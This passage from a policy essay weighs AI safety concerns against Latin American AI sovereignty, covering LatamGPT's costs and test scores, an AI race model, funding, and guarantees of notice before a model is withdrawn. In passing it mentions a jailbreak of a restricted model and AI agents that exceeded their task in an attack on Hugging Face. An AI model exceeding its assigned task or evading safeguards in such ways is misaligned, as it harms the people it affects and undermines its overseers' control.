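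American pressure is a further risk. Amigo notes that in June Anthropic accused the Chinese company Alibaba of using Claude's answers on a massive scale to train its own models, a technique called distillation, and asked Congress for sanctions. The US government already lists Alibaba as a company linked to the Chinese armed forces. A Latin American government that built its services on an Alibaba model might have to explain that choice to American trade negotiators, even if it ran the model on its own servers. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore think open-weight models are both more capable and more politically exposed than people usually assume.

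If Anthropic's accusation is correct, some of the Chinese models' quality also comes from the American ones. In that case, stricter control of access in the United States could slow the development of the open-weight models that other countries keep as a fallback. Amigo still thinks Chile should evaluate Chinese models against explicit security and data standards rather than rule them out automatically. He worries that officials will otherwise choose on price alone. That seems reasonable, since GLM-5.2, the open model he discusses from the Chinese company Z.ai, costs a fraction of what the closed American alternatives do.

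### Evidence that would change minds

The case for restriction depends on how long it delays wider access and what defenders do in that time. If the selected organisations using Mythos repair most of the serious flaws it finds before any downloadable model can find them, sovereignty critics would have to admit that everyone, including Latin American users of the repaired software, gained from the delay. If the flaws are still open when an equally capable model can be downloaded, a few organisations will have had a private advantage and the public will have had little protection. In the narrower case of Amazon's jailbreak, the delay achieved nothing if Anthropic's tests are sound, because other models could already do the same work.

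The strongest evidence against open weights would be a large attack using a downloaded model, by people a closed service would have refused or caught. The Chinese hackers whom Anthropic exposed in November 2025 are not an example, since they used a closed model. The Kimi K3 results make such an attack more plausible, but they come from a simulation, which cannot show how many people would attempt one.

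How Washington uses the power next time will help show whether some safety advocates are right to trust it with the decision. If it cut off Brazil's access during a dispute over tariffs or a court case, the small group of trusted users would start to look like the concentration of power that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar fear. Moderate sovereignty critics such as Amigo might be reassured if American officials promised notice before a suspension and kept the promise when it was inconvenient.

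Either result would matter less to people who want to halt development. They would reconsider if researchers found a dependable way to control very capable systems, but the July attack on Hugging Face suggests that researchers have not. Their opponents would take a halt more seriously if someone showed that inspectors could verify it in both the United States and China.

Some of the disagreement would remain whatever this evidence showed. A critic in Santiago may accept that Fable was dangerous and that Washington was right to suspect it, but still object that no Chilean had a say.

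## Do national AI projects reduce dependence or add to the race?

Some sovereignty critics want the region to gain a say in AI by building its own. Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence (CENIA) coordinates a regional language model, LatamGPT, and Brazil has a multibillion-dollar national AI plan. Such projects may worry safety advocates, since another developer can add competition and pressure to hurry. A simple model of AI races shows that the amount of added pressure depends largely on how close the newcomer is to the leaders.

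### Why a rival's distance matters

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team starts with a random amount of capability and chooses a level of safety from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended, so a level of 0.7 means a 30% chance of disaster.

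Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus its "enmity", which measures how much it minds losing. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, and one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

When every team knows how capable the others are, the leader has to keep the runner-up from cutting precautions to overtake it. Armstrong and colleagues calculate that the leader's safety then equals the capability gap between the top two teams divided by enmity, up to 1.

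Suppose the leader's capability is 1.0, the follower's is 0.6 and enmity is 0.5. If the leader took every precaution, the follower could win by setting its own safety just under 0.6. Winning would be worth almost 0.6 to the follower, while letting the leader succeed would be worth only 0.5. The leader therefore lowers its safety to 0.8, which is the capability gap (0.4) divided by enmity (0.5). The follower would then have to set its safety below 0.4 to win, which would be worth less than the 0.4 it can expect by staying out. It gives up, and the leader wins with a 20% chance of disaster.

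A follower with a capability of 0.3 would not have this effect. It could beat a fully careful leader only by going below 0.3, and it would rather accept the 0.5. The formula gives these results for a leader with a capability of 1.0:

| Other teams' capability | Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 30% |
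| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.8 and 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |

If the leader already has a close rival, a distant third team changes nothing. But when hostility is high, a distant follower can matter because it will take almost any risk to stop the leader from winning.

Extra teams usually raise the danger because the best two tend to be closer in capability. If capabilities range from 0 to 1 and enmity is 1, the chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. But extra teams can lower the danger when each team knows only its own capability, because weak teams then take the risks and are unlikely to win against many others. If capabilities range from 0 to 6 and enmity is 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 2.1% with two teams to 0.5% with five.

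Nobody can measure enmity on such a scale, so the percentages illustrate the argument and are not predictions. The model also leaves out harm from teams that lose, though a developer well behind the leader could still release an AI system that helps hackers. It leaves out countries without a team as well, although a disaster could hit them too.

### LatamGPT's size and cost

LatamGPT started as Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta with 70 billion parameters. The Latin American team trained it further on regional text and then taught it to follow instructions. According to a copy of the model card on Hugging Face, the text came to about 297 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). It covers 20 countries, and more than 75 institutions helped gather it.

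Florez (2026), who heads this stage of the training, estimates the computing required in the presentation *Latam GPT* by multiplying six by the number of parameters and the number of tokens, a standard formula. That gives 1.26 × 10^23 operations, or six days on 128 Nvidia H200 chips at a cost of about $360,000. Six days looks optimistic because each chip would have to run at close to Nvidia's advertised maximum speed.

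By the same formula, Meta's original training on 15 trillion tokens took fifty times as much computing as the Latin American training. Meta therefore did about 98% of the computing behind LatamGPT. The Latin American share is roughly one eight-hundredth of 10^26 operations, the threshold at which the American AI Diffusion rule of 2025 would have controlled a model.

Euronews (2026) puts LatamGPT's funding at $550,000, mainly from CAF, the region's development bank. Rivero (2026), in *LatamGPT Navigates the Gap Between Regional Aspiration and Market Realities*, gives the same total but attributes about $300,000 to CENIA and $250,000 to CAF. The University of Tarapacá in northern Chile also invested $10 million in a supercomputing centre, where the team plans to train later versions.

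### What the region gained

President Gabriel Boric launched LatamGPT on 10 February 2026, saying that the region was defending its identity and its right to exist. The team released the parameters on 1 June. In July, the project's Hugging Face page, *LatamGPT*, showed 891 downloads.

The project uses technology from several of the firms whose dominance it was supposed to offset. The team developed the first version on Amazon's cloud. Levy Daniel (2026), in *What Does AI Sovereignty Mean for Latin America?*, adds that Copuchat, a public chat tool that collects data for training, relies on a model from OpenAI. Levy Daniel complains that the project was presented at its launch as a step towards sovereignty with barely any mention of these foreign components, but does not object to foreign components as such.

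LatamGPT now runs on Microsoft's cloud, Azure. TeleSemana's *Microsoft aportará US$250.000 en créditos de Azure* (2026) reports that Microsoft and CENIA signed a two-year memorandum in October 2026, starting with $250,000 in Azure credits to use by February 2027. The credits equal nearly half the original budget, but CENIA can spend them only with Microsoft.

Like any open-weight model, LatamGPT protects a ministry from suddenly losing access, but Meta's Llama already did that. LatamGPT's own contribution has to be its regional knowledge or the skills its engineers acquired.

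The gain in knowledge is small so far. *What LatamGPT Knows (and Doesn't)*, a blog post by a researcher who writes as vgaraujov, compares LatamGPT with the version of Llama 3.1 that Meta itself trained to follow instructions. On 104,847 questions about Latin American culture, LatamGPT answered 39.5% correctly and Llama 37.6%. On 500 questions that people had reviewed, LatamGPT scored 54.2% and Llama 51.6%, but Google's Gemma 4, a newer and smaller model, scored 67%.

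On a general reasoning test in Spanish, LatamGPT scored 45.8%, compared with 61.5% for Llama. vgaraujov suspects catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses old abilities as it learns new material. Florez shows a similar drop on an English test during training, from 73% to 63%. These results come from single runs on one release, but they give the leading developers no reason to speed up. Bove (2026) reports in *Inteligencia artificial* that Rodrigo Durán, who heads CENIA, doesn't want to compete with other initiatives.

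The absence of published safety tests is more worrying. The model card on Hugging Face includes no test results and leaves filters and evaluations to whoever uses the model. In it, the team promises a technical report soon. The team started from Meta's raw model, not the version Meta had trained to refuse dangerous requests, so it could not simply rely on Meta's safeguards. Florez lists a further alignment stage in the training plan, but the card for the released version doesn't mention one.

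LatamGPT's model card warns against using the model in health or education without additional controls. Yet several Chilean municipalities were already testing it to reduce school dropout and improve public health services, according to Brookings' *Latam-GPT and the search for AI sovereignty* (2025). The risk this project creates is a wrong answer about a student or a patient, which is small compared with a catastrophe.

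### Brazil's larger plan

Brazil has more money and most of the region's AI chips. In 2024 the government presented a national AI plan with about R$23 billion of planned investment through 2028, including one of the world's most powerful supercomputers. The largest part, about R$14 billion, is for innovation in businesses rather than for a national model.

The total is intended spending, and actual spending on compute is harder to establish. Anthony (2025) wrote in *On the Path to AI Sovereignty, AI Agency Offers a Shortcut* that early investments in domestic compute had reached hundreds of millions of dollars in countries such as Brazil and India, but did not give Brazil's share.

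How much a national AI project adds to the race depends more on how many chips it uses to train one model than on the size of the plan. A supercomputer that hundreds of university teams share for medicine, climate and language research does not make Brazil a competitor to OpenAI. Brazil would look more like one if its government reserved the same machine for a year to train a general-purpose model.

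### Sovereignty as a product

Nvidia earns money from a national AI project whether or not the project makes the country more independent. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, tells governments that every country needs sovereign AI, and the company works with more than ten of them. Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* that technology firms have turned a contested political aim into products such as chips, cloud services and language models. The seller can then define sovereignty, often as a technical feature such as encryption or domestic data storage.

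They compare these firms to twentieth-century oil companies in the Middle East. Aramco, then an American company, described its business in Saudi Arabia as a partnership and hired historians and political scientists to tell an appealing story about it. In Iran, the British company that later became BP calculated the government's royalties with complicated formulas, which let it offer compromises on the formula without giving up control of the oil. Later contracts gave producing countries more authority on paper, but they could use little of it without the expertise to examine what the companies were doing. The companies had trained local workers mainly to operate equipment and kept much of the engineering and research elsewhere.

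Yew and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect, because the oil companies came for something the country already had, while AI companies come to sell. They answer that AI companies can also take resources, such as the data people generate by using a service. But oil gave governments bargaining power that AI does not. A state that nationalised its oil fields still had the oil, whereas a state that seized a data centre would have chips that soon become outdated and no right to the supplier's next model.

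The most useful lesson is to judge suppliers partly on the training they provide. After Saudi Arabia nationalised Aramco, the company began to score its suppliers on how much they trained local staff, did research in the country and paid in Saudi salaries. A similar score for AI could distinguish training in skills that engineers can use on any supplier's equipment from training in one supplier's tools. For example, Nvidia's NeMo software for building models is open source, but using it in a finished service requires a licence that starts at $4,500 per chip per year. At that rate, licences for 128 chips would cost $576,000 a year, more than LatamGPT's original budget.

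LatamGPT would score fairly well on training people. Its engineers learned to prepare data and to divide the training of a large model among many chips, skills they could use again with another company's hardware. Rivero reports that the project gave practical training to hundreds of technologists and data scientists. But the region has struggled to sustain shared projects. In 2009, South American governments announced a fibre-optic network to reduce their dependence on internet routes through the United States, but they never built it. Levy Daniel notes that, as of May 2026, CENIA had not published a plan for LatamGPT's future funding.

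### Control without ownership

If owning a model does little for a country's independence, its government might do better to negotiate the terms on which it uses models owned by others. *Operationalizing AI Sovereignty Through Agency, Interoperability, and Openness* (Belli, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment essay by a law professor in Rio de Janeiro, defends this approach. It judges a country by whether it can switch suppliers, impose conditions, adapt technology to its needs and help write the rules. A localised cloud that depends on a foreign provider, or a national AI system built on a model that someone else controls, may fail this test.

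Anthony cites Singapore, whose government found that commercial models served English speakers better than speakers of local languages. It therefore invested in its own data and model-building skills, but was willing to train in data centres abroad. By the same reasoning, the tax ministry in the earlier example might gain more from a second supplier and a contract with clear exit terms than from a national model that performs worse.

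Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, make a similar argument with a formula in which a country's control over its models grows with its spending on them, plus a bonus proportional to its data capacity multiplied by its compute capacity. A country that scores 0.8 on data but 0.1 on compute gets a bonus proportional to 0.08, while one that scores 0.5 on both gets one proportional to 0.25. LatamGPT is close to the first case, with a good regional collection of text and little compute of its own. However, the formula describes a single country planning its budget and leaves out how rivals might react, so a government that relied on it could set off a race without noticing. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model leaves out dependence, so a government that relied on that model would overlook its own.

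The main objection to control without ownership is that it leaves the hierarchy in place. Florez argues that whoever owns the models will capture the productivity gains while everyone else rents. If the Colombian government could switch freely between three American suppliers, it would probably pay less and get better service, but the profits would still go abroad and Washington could still give orders to all three. Belli concedes that regulation alone cannot remove such inequalities, and that openness can even reinforce them when large firms build free software into their own products. He therefore also wants public investment and shared regional infrastructure.

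Florez is right about the rent, but LatamGPT does not end it. People who want the most capable assistant will still choose a foreign one, as Levy Daniel points out. Only a competitive frontier model would change that, and Latin American governments are spending far less than it would cost. For now, they are choosing between weaker and stronger bargaining positions within the same hierarchy.

The text collected for LatamGPT could help in that bargaining. Levy Daniel suggests that the institutions behind the project could press leading AI companies to include it in their models. Giving the text away would improve those companies' products and leave the region just as dependent. The institutions could instead ask for something in return, such as lower prices for public schools or a promise of notice before any suspension of service.

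### Which projects matter for safety

Safety advocates who worry about racing have most reason to oppose a project that could bring another developer close to the leading ones. No Latin American country is near that point alone, but a coalition might get there. Yew and colleagues describe partnerships, such as those France has pursued with India and the United Arab Emirates, that aim to create a "third pole" of AI power beside the United States and China. If Brazil joined one with enough money and chips to catch up, the leading developers would have a new reason to cut their testing short. Advocates who mainly fear a single winner might still welcome a third pole, but they would have to decide whether having another check on the leaders justified the added pressure to rush.

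LatamGPT is too far behind to add to the race, so safety advocates can ignore it as a competitor. Its regional structure also fits the advice of Armstrong and colleagues, who recommend merging teams and reducing hostility between them. Safety advocates should still press CENIA to publish safety tests before schools and clinics rely on the model.

AI safety advocates have good reason to support projects that help a country examine, replace or switch off the AI it uses. Public servants could use a modest computing centre to test foreign models in Portuguese or Quechua, and to practise moving a service from one supplier to another. A regional safety institute could share its chips.

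Chips that can test models can also train them, so the size of the centre matters. Even at the optimistic speed in Florez's estimate, 128 chips would need thirteen years to perform 10^26 operations, while 10,000 would need about two months. An AI safety advocate could support the smaller centre without much worry, but would want to know what the larger one was for.

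## Why the two groups distrust each other

Each group suspects that the other's cause serves somebody else's interests. When a safety advocate asks what a 10,000-chip centre is for, a sovereignty critic may ask who pays the advocate's salary. Most of this dispute took place in the United States and Europe, so much of the evidence comes from there, but Latin American writers have taken up several of the accusations.

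### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harm

The most common accusation is that warnings about extinction draw attention and money away from people whom AI is already harming. It owes much to the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, a former co-lead of Google's AI ethics team, and the philosopher Émile Torres. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for a loosely connected set of beliefs popular in Silicon Valley, including transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to enhance human abilities. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the institute Gebru founded, traces the drive to build AGI to twentieth-century eugenics. It argues that the people behind this drive centralise power while using the language of safety to avoid accountability.

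Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, questions whether the label explains anything, because it groups people who want to build AGI as fast as possible with people who would ban it. Torres replies that the two camps picture nearly the same future, but a ban on AGI and a race to build it would have very different effects on a ministry in Quito. The origins of an idea also don't determine whether a warning based on it is correct.

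The complaint that hypothetical risks draw attention away from current harms doesn't depend on that history. When the Future of Life Institute called for a pause in March 2023, it cited a paper co-written by Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," she told Reuters (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*). Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the industry, said hypothetical risks distracted from the enforcement needed now (AI Now Institute, *Elon Musk and several other technologists call for a pause*).

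The journal article *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* takes a position closer to the sovereignty critics. It accepts that existential risks deserve some attention, but argues that neither predictions of doom nor the usual list of immediate harms captures what AI does to the global South. One of its authors had written elsewhere that framing AI as an existential risk encourages investment in the digital economy and treats colonial injustice as collateral damage.

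In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the German non-profit AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) explain how concern for the far future could displace concern for present harms. Some safety advocates are longtermists, who think that effects on the far future should dominate today's decisions. If a trillion people might live in the future, a 1% risk of extinction means an expected loss of ten billion lives, about fifteen times the population of Latin America. By this reasoning, any harm confined to the present matters less. Loi and colleagues add that the 1% is only an opinion, gathered by polling experts about something that has never happened.

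Even counting only the eight billion people now alive, a 1% risk of killing everyone amounts to 80 million deaths on average, so the dispute is about how likely the catastrophe is. Some critics formed their view of that likelihood when AI systems were much weaker. In Popular Science's *There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter*, the linguist Emily Bender, one of Mitchell's co-authors, objected in 2023 that nobody was developing a "digital mind". The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 didn't need a mind in her sense to exceed their task. But Bender agreed that the companies were in an out-of-control race, and she named the concentration of power as one of the dangers.

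### What the experiments found

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the accusation on the public. They registered their hypotheses in advance and ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI catastrophes, about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. Depending on the study, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were and how much they would matter.

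The catastrophe headlines strengthened participants' belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. They didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which participants in the third study considered more likely than catastrophe whichever headlines they had read.

The second study gave the critics some support. The catastrophe headlines lowered the perceived impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, but this result narrowly missed the usual standard of significance once Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested. The larger third study found a change of 0.11 points in the opposite direction, which could easily be chance.

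The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make Americans or Britons care much less about bias or jobs. They do not show what years of such coverage would do. Participants also rated each risk separately, so they could score every risk highly, whereas a legislature with time for one AI bill has to choose. The experiments included no sample from Latin America, where people might react differently to warnings from foreign companies, and did not examine how foundations or governments spend money. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes described the result more cautiously than the title does, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not automatically come at the expense of present ones.

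Warnings of extinction may not hold enough public attention to displace other concerns. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about existential risk have failed to mobilise people for long, and that concern rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. If so, safety advocates have a practical reason to discuss the harms their critics accuse them of ignoring.

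The claim is more plausible for money than for public opinion, but there is less research on money. Loi and colleagues cite $336 million that Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, directed to AI safety research. That shows what the funder preferred, but the money might not have gone to work on bias otherwise. Other funders kept supporting that work when extinction made the news. The Ford Foundation gave Gebru's institute $1 million over three years in 2021 and $1.1 million over two years in August 2023. That November, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work focused on AI's present harms. These figures don't show how much Latin American organisations gained or lost.

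### Companies as guardians

Latin American commentators often direct their suspicion at the companies. The columnist León Palafox wrote about the American order of June 2026 against Anthropic's models in *La nueva religión de Silicon Valley y el día que la excomulgaron*, published in the Mexican newspaper El Financiero eleven days after the order. Palafox (2026) describes AI companies that present themselves as custodians of an almost sacred technology and decide which model to release, which ability to hide, which user to trust and which country to treat as a risk. In June, he writes, the American government turned that logic against one of those companies, Anthropic.

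The power that Palafox describes is real, but the June order cost Anthropic sales of its best product, which complicates the idea that posing as a guardian is simply good business. A Mexican customer could reply that the company and Washington were competing for control of the product, and that neither had offered Mexico any of that control.

In *El discurso de la IA*, an article in the Mexican magazine Letras Libres, Espino (2026) complains that executives such as Elon Musk, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman want to be prophets of AI's future to avoid answering for what their companies do now. Loi and colleagues similarly argue that the companies keep their profits if AI stays under control, and that the profits no longer matter if it causes human extinction. Warning about extinction therefore costs a company little, but a rule about the data it uses today might be very expensive.

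That argument holds for warnings but not for many of the remedies that safety advocates propose. A pause in training, a mandatory test before release or liability for accidents would cost money long before any extinction.

Critics also fear regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Expensive safety rules can protect large companies from smaller competitors. A compulsory audit that costs $5 million a year would take 0.05% of revenue from a developer with sales of $10 billion and 25% from one with sales of $20 million. LatamGPT's entire original budget would have paid for about six weeks of such an audit. Legislators can avoid much of this problem by applying the rule only above a high threshold of training compute, which LatamGPT would not come near.

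The companies' lobbying record is the best evidence against the claim that they want safety rules. Transformer's *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy*, a 2024 article by a journalist who considers himself a safety advocate, gives examples. OpenAI publicly called for regulation but lobbied to weaken the EU's AI Act. Meta had about thirty lobbyists working on AI in the United States. Two thirds of the meetings that members of the European Parliament held about AI in 2023 were with industry and trade associations, according to the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory.

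Companies can also exploit the critics' argument. Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, urged governments to focus on current problems rather than speculative future risks. A writer for Transformer doubts that concern for present harms motivated Meta, and thinks a quarrel between the two groups helps companies that want no rules.

These examples are strong evidence against the theory that AI safety regulation is the industry's own project. Companies may still be using safety talk to sell products, because a firm can advertise how powerful its model is while opposing a binding test of it. Critics would do better to judge a company by whether it accepts rules that cost it money, and to judge independent campaigners separately.

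AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that talk of existential risk portrays flawed systems as all-powerful, encourages people to adopt them, and supports an arms race in which the United States must keep dangerous tools from China. It says increasingly aggressive export controls followed. These controls affected Latin America directly when the AI Diffusion rule put none of its countries in the most trusted group. Military rivalry and commercial interest also explain the controls, so safety advocates are at most partly responsible. But those who endorse such controls, even with good intentions, can expect distrust from the countries that lose access.

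### Who pays for each side

Safety work in Latin America depends heavily on foreign money, most of it connected to effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good and counts extinction risk among its priorities. The Brazilian researcher who mapped the region's safety work estimates that Open Philanthropy has spent roughly $800,000 building it up. That estimate looks too low. Condor Camp, a programme that brought Brazilian students together to discuss existential risk, received $301,197 in June 2023, according to Longterm Wiki's *Condor Camp*, and Open Philanthropy lists another $652,465 for 2024. These two grants alone exceed the estimate, although the camp covered more than AI.

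Open Philanthropy also granted $390,155 for a research programme on catastrophic AI risk hosted by ITAM, a university in Mexico City. It gave $110,000 to the Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, a group based in Spain that also studies Latin America, for policy research and diplomacy in both regions (Open Philanthropy, *Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales*).

| Project | Who pays | Amount |
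|---|---|---|
| Condor Camp, Brazil | Open Philanthropy | $953,662 |
| AI risk programme at ITAM, Mexico | Open Philanthropy | $390,155 |
| LatamGPT, original budget | CAF and CENIA | $550,000 |
| LatamGPT, cloud credits | Microsoft | $250,000 |
| Supercomputing centre, northern Chile | University of Tarapacá | $10 million |

These sums are far too small to have displaced much sovereignty work. The Brazilian and Mexican safety programmes together received $1.34 million, a tiny fraction of the spending set out in Brazil's national AI plan. The sums are also small for the funder, which awarded nineteen times as much to BlueDot Impact, an organisation that trains people to work on AI safety.

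The funders' links to AI companies give critics a better reason for suspicion. Open Philanthropy's main donor, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. In 2017 the organisation gave OpenAI $30 million, and its director joined OpenAI's board. Reuters reported that the Musk Foundation was a major donor to the Future of Life Institute when it called for a pause in 2023, and Musk announced his own AI company a few months later. A donor with shares in a developer can gain or lose from the policies that grantees recommend. That is a conflict of interest even if nobody acts on it, though these links don't prove that a student in Brazil learned to favour Anthropic.

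Loi and colleagues describe how money can buy access to lawmakers. In 2022 an Open Philanthropy fellowship placed Max Katz with US senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. The example shows that a funder had someone close to the decisions, but not what Katz changed. Loi and colleagues give no similar example from a Latin American legislature.

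Foreign funding has also proved unreliable. Condor Camp and the AI Futures Fellowship at ITAM have both closed. Earlier, the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022 deprived effective altruists in the region of a major source of money and led them to cancel outreach. A local university might reasonably hesitate to create a permanent post with a partner that could close in two years. The largest surviving community is in Buenos Aires, where the AI Safety Hub has a couple of hundred members and offers a six-month scholarship with mentoring.

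Sovereignty projects have awkward funders too. LatamGPT's support from CAF is easier to defend as public money because CAF belongs mostly to governments in the region. But LatamGPT also relied on Amazon and now runs on Microsoft's cloud, a more direct tie to the dominant companies than most safety programmes have. *AI regulation talk*, a 2026 essay in Bot Populi, a publication focused on the global South, warns that corporate philanthropy is filling the gap as rich countries cut aid, and that the companies get a place to test their products in return. OpenAI started a $50 million fund for non-profits, and Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia offer money or infrastructure.

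An advocate of sovereignty who accepts Azure credits can hardly reject a safety grant just because the money is American. It would be more consistent to ask recipients of either what the funder can veto and whether they could continue their work without that support. Public science councils in Brazil, Argentina, Chile and Mexico could be an alternative source of funding, but they have no identifiable budget lines for AI safety.

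### What safety advocates hold against the sovereignty camp

Safety advocates see projects and laws that ignore the dangers they consider most serious. For example, LatamGPT's team released the model without publishing safety tests.

The region's laws are another source of frustration. Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Mexico and Peru have modelled AI laws or bills on the EU's AI Act, and these deal mainly with harm from the use of AI. Peru's was the first with binding general rules to take effect. None of these laws or bills has a provision on loss of control or sets a training-compute threshold, although Brazil's bill covers general-purpose models and serious incidents. No Latin American government runs a working AI safety institute or belongs to the international network of such institutes, which includes Kenya.

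The gap is understandable. Peru could do little to enforce a law requiring developers to keep frontier models under control, because the companies it would apply to have their laboratories in California and Hangzhou. A legislator can achieve more by regulating the bank or clinic that uses the model. Latin American legislators have concentrated on present harms and left catastrophe almost untouched, which also counts against the displacement argument, at least in Latin America.

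Still, a government could take some measures without power over a foreign laboratory, such as testing the models its own agencies use or requiring those agencies to report accidents. If it does neither, safety advocates may conclude that officials care who owns a system but not what it does.

Many of the sovereignty critics also care about safety. In the 2023 Montevideo Declaration, Latin American AI researchers objected to the extraction of data and the loss of jobs. Fernando Schapachnik, an Argentine computer scientist who signed it, explained in El Dipló that the signatories also wanted criteria for risk and safeguards in the design of AI applications, which safety advocates could readily support.

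### Who gets into the room

Exclusion from meetings can cause distrust even among people who agree on the substance. In November 2023 Britain held the first global AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Three of its four round tables on risk dealt with subjects related to catastrophe, such as misuse and loss of control, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said existing international bodies and national governments were better placed to handle other harms. Brazil and Chile signed the declaration, so Latin American governments were not shut out, but they had not chosen the summit's theme.

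On the second day, Amba Kak, who directs the AI Now Institute, warned the government leaders and company executives there that a handful of private actors were entrenching their dominance over the economy and social institutions. The AI Now Institute's *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2* (2023) records her argument that ever larger models increase demand for chips, cloud capacity and data that few companies control. She said this concentration was deepening global inequality and creating single points of failure in the financial system.

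Kak described herself as one of "woefully few civil society voices" present, and wanted people without a commercial interest in the outcome to lead the discussion. She also asked "safety for whom?", and a sovereignty critic could have asked the same question.

Kak's reaction to that day's testing announcement was close to what many safety advocates want. She welcomed independent tests before release but called the companies' voluntary promises fragile until legislators made them binding. She wanted truly independent evaluators and a rule barring developers from releasing a system widely until they had shown that they had dealt with its risks. Her speech therefore suggests a dispute over who was present and which harms counted more than hostility to safety testing.

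The imbalance extended well beyond one summit. *Advancing a More Global Agenda for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Anthony, Sharma and Noor, 2024) cites a 2020 count of 214 initiatives on AI ethics, governance and social good, 58% of which began in Europe or North America. It argues that people in the global South often worry more about extraction, exclusion and marginalisation than about the system failures that dominate Northern ideas of safety. People in the region can also find it hard to get a complaint to those responsible. Someone in Lima who has been wronged by an algorithm may contact the company's regional office and find that its staff handle sales, while the people responsible for trustworthy AI work in the United States.

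Later summits widened the agenda, but critics did not get the rules they wanted. According to Bot Populi's essay, sixteen companies promised in Seoul in 2024 to publish safety frameworks and withhold models that were too dangerous. At the Paris summit in 2025, governments gave more attention to development and inequality, and only noted the safety commitments. The Delhi declaration of 2026, which more than ninety countries endorsed, still relied on voluntary measures by industry.

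OpenAI and others did publish frameworks, so Bot Populi goes too far in calling the Seoul pledges empty promises. But OpenAI later revised its framework to let it adjust its precautions if a rival releases a risky system, which shows how easily a voluntary promise can change. A safety advocate might conclude from these summits that a broader agenda reduces attention to catastrophe. The Bot Populi essay instead blames companies and the Trump administration for resisting binding rules. If that is right, both groups lost to the same opponents.

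### Suspicions that evidence could settle

Information that is fairly easy to obtain would reduce some of this distrust. Researchers could repeat Hoes and Gilardi's experiments in Spanish and Portuguese, and ask participants to divide a fixed budget between risks so that they had to prioritize. CENIA could publish safety tests of LatamGPT. Safety groups could publish their grant agreements, including any conditions on what they may study or say, and sovereignty projects could do the same with their cloud contracts.

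Publication would not remove a conflict of interest. If Moskovitz or a foundation he supports profits when Anthropic does, a Brazilian institute that tests Anthropic's models with his money has a conflict, even if its staff are honest. The institute could pay for those tests with public funds instead. CENIA would need a similar arrangement before anyone relied on it to compare Microsoft's cloud with a competitor's. Publication also would not settle the dispute over who may use the most capable models, because some countries would lose access even if they knew why.

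It is much harder to show that distrust has prevented the two groups from working together in Latin America. The Brazilian researcher reports that local institutions are wary of appearing to serve a foreign agenda, but does not describe a joint project that failed for this reason. Most of the hostile statements on record come from people in the United States and Europe.

A simpler explanation for much of the silence is that many sovereignty critics may never have met a local safety advocate. The region's oldest AI safety groups date only from 2022, no Latin American university has a laboratory devoted to technical safety research, and two of the best-known programmes have already closed. Where the two groups share members, they seem able to combine the subjects, as AI Safety Brazil does by covering topics from biased software to catastrophic risk.

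## Policies and alliances both groups could support

Groups that do not share members need something specific to cooperate on, such as a contract clause, a law or a budget. Six policies could attract people from both groups, though the groups would usually want them for different reasons and would disagree on some details.

### Notice before a model disappears

Advance warning became an obvious request after the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models. Both the supplier and Washington would have to guarantee it, because a company cannot promise to disobey its own government. The supplier could promise a public service ninety days' notice before withdrawing a model, and keep an older version running in the meantime. Washington could promise to exempt named public services from any new licence requirement for the same ninety days.

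Woodward and Rogoyski list negotiated guarantees first among the measures they recommend to countries without a frontier developer. They explain that ordinary continuity plans did not help in June because those plans assume a supplier has failed, whereas Anthropic was working normally and the law stopped it. Customers who used the models through the big cloud platforms lost access at the same time, so a second reseller would not have protected them.

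Advance notice of a cut-off can be very valuable. The ministry in the earlier example saved R$50 million a year by using a foreign service and stood to lose R$1 billion from a sudden cut-off, so it would break even if the chance of one was 5% a year. If ninety days' notice reduced the loss to R$200 million, the ministry could accept a chance of up to 25% a year.

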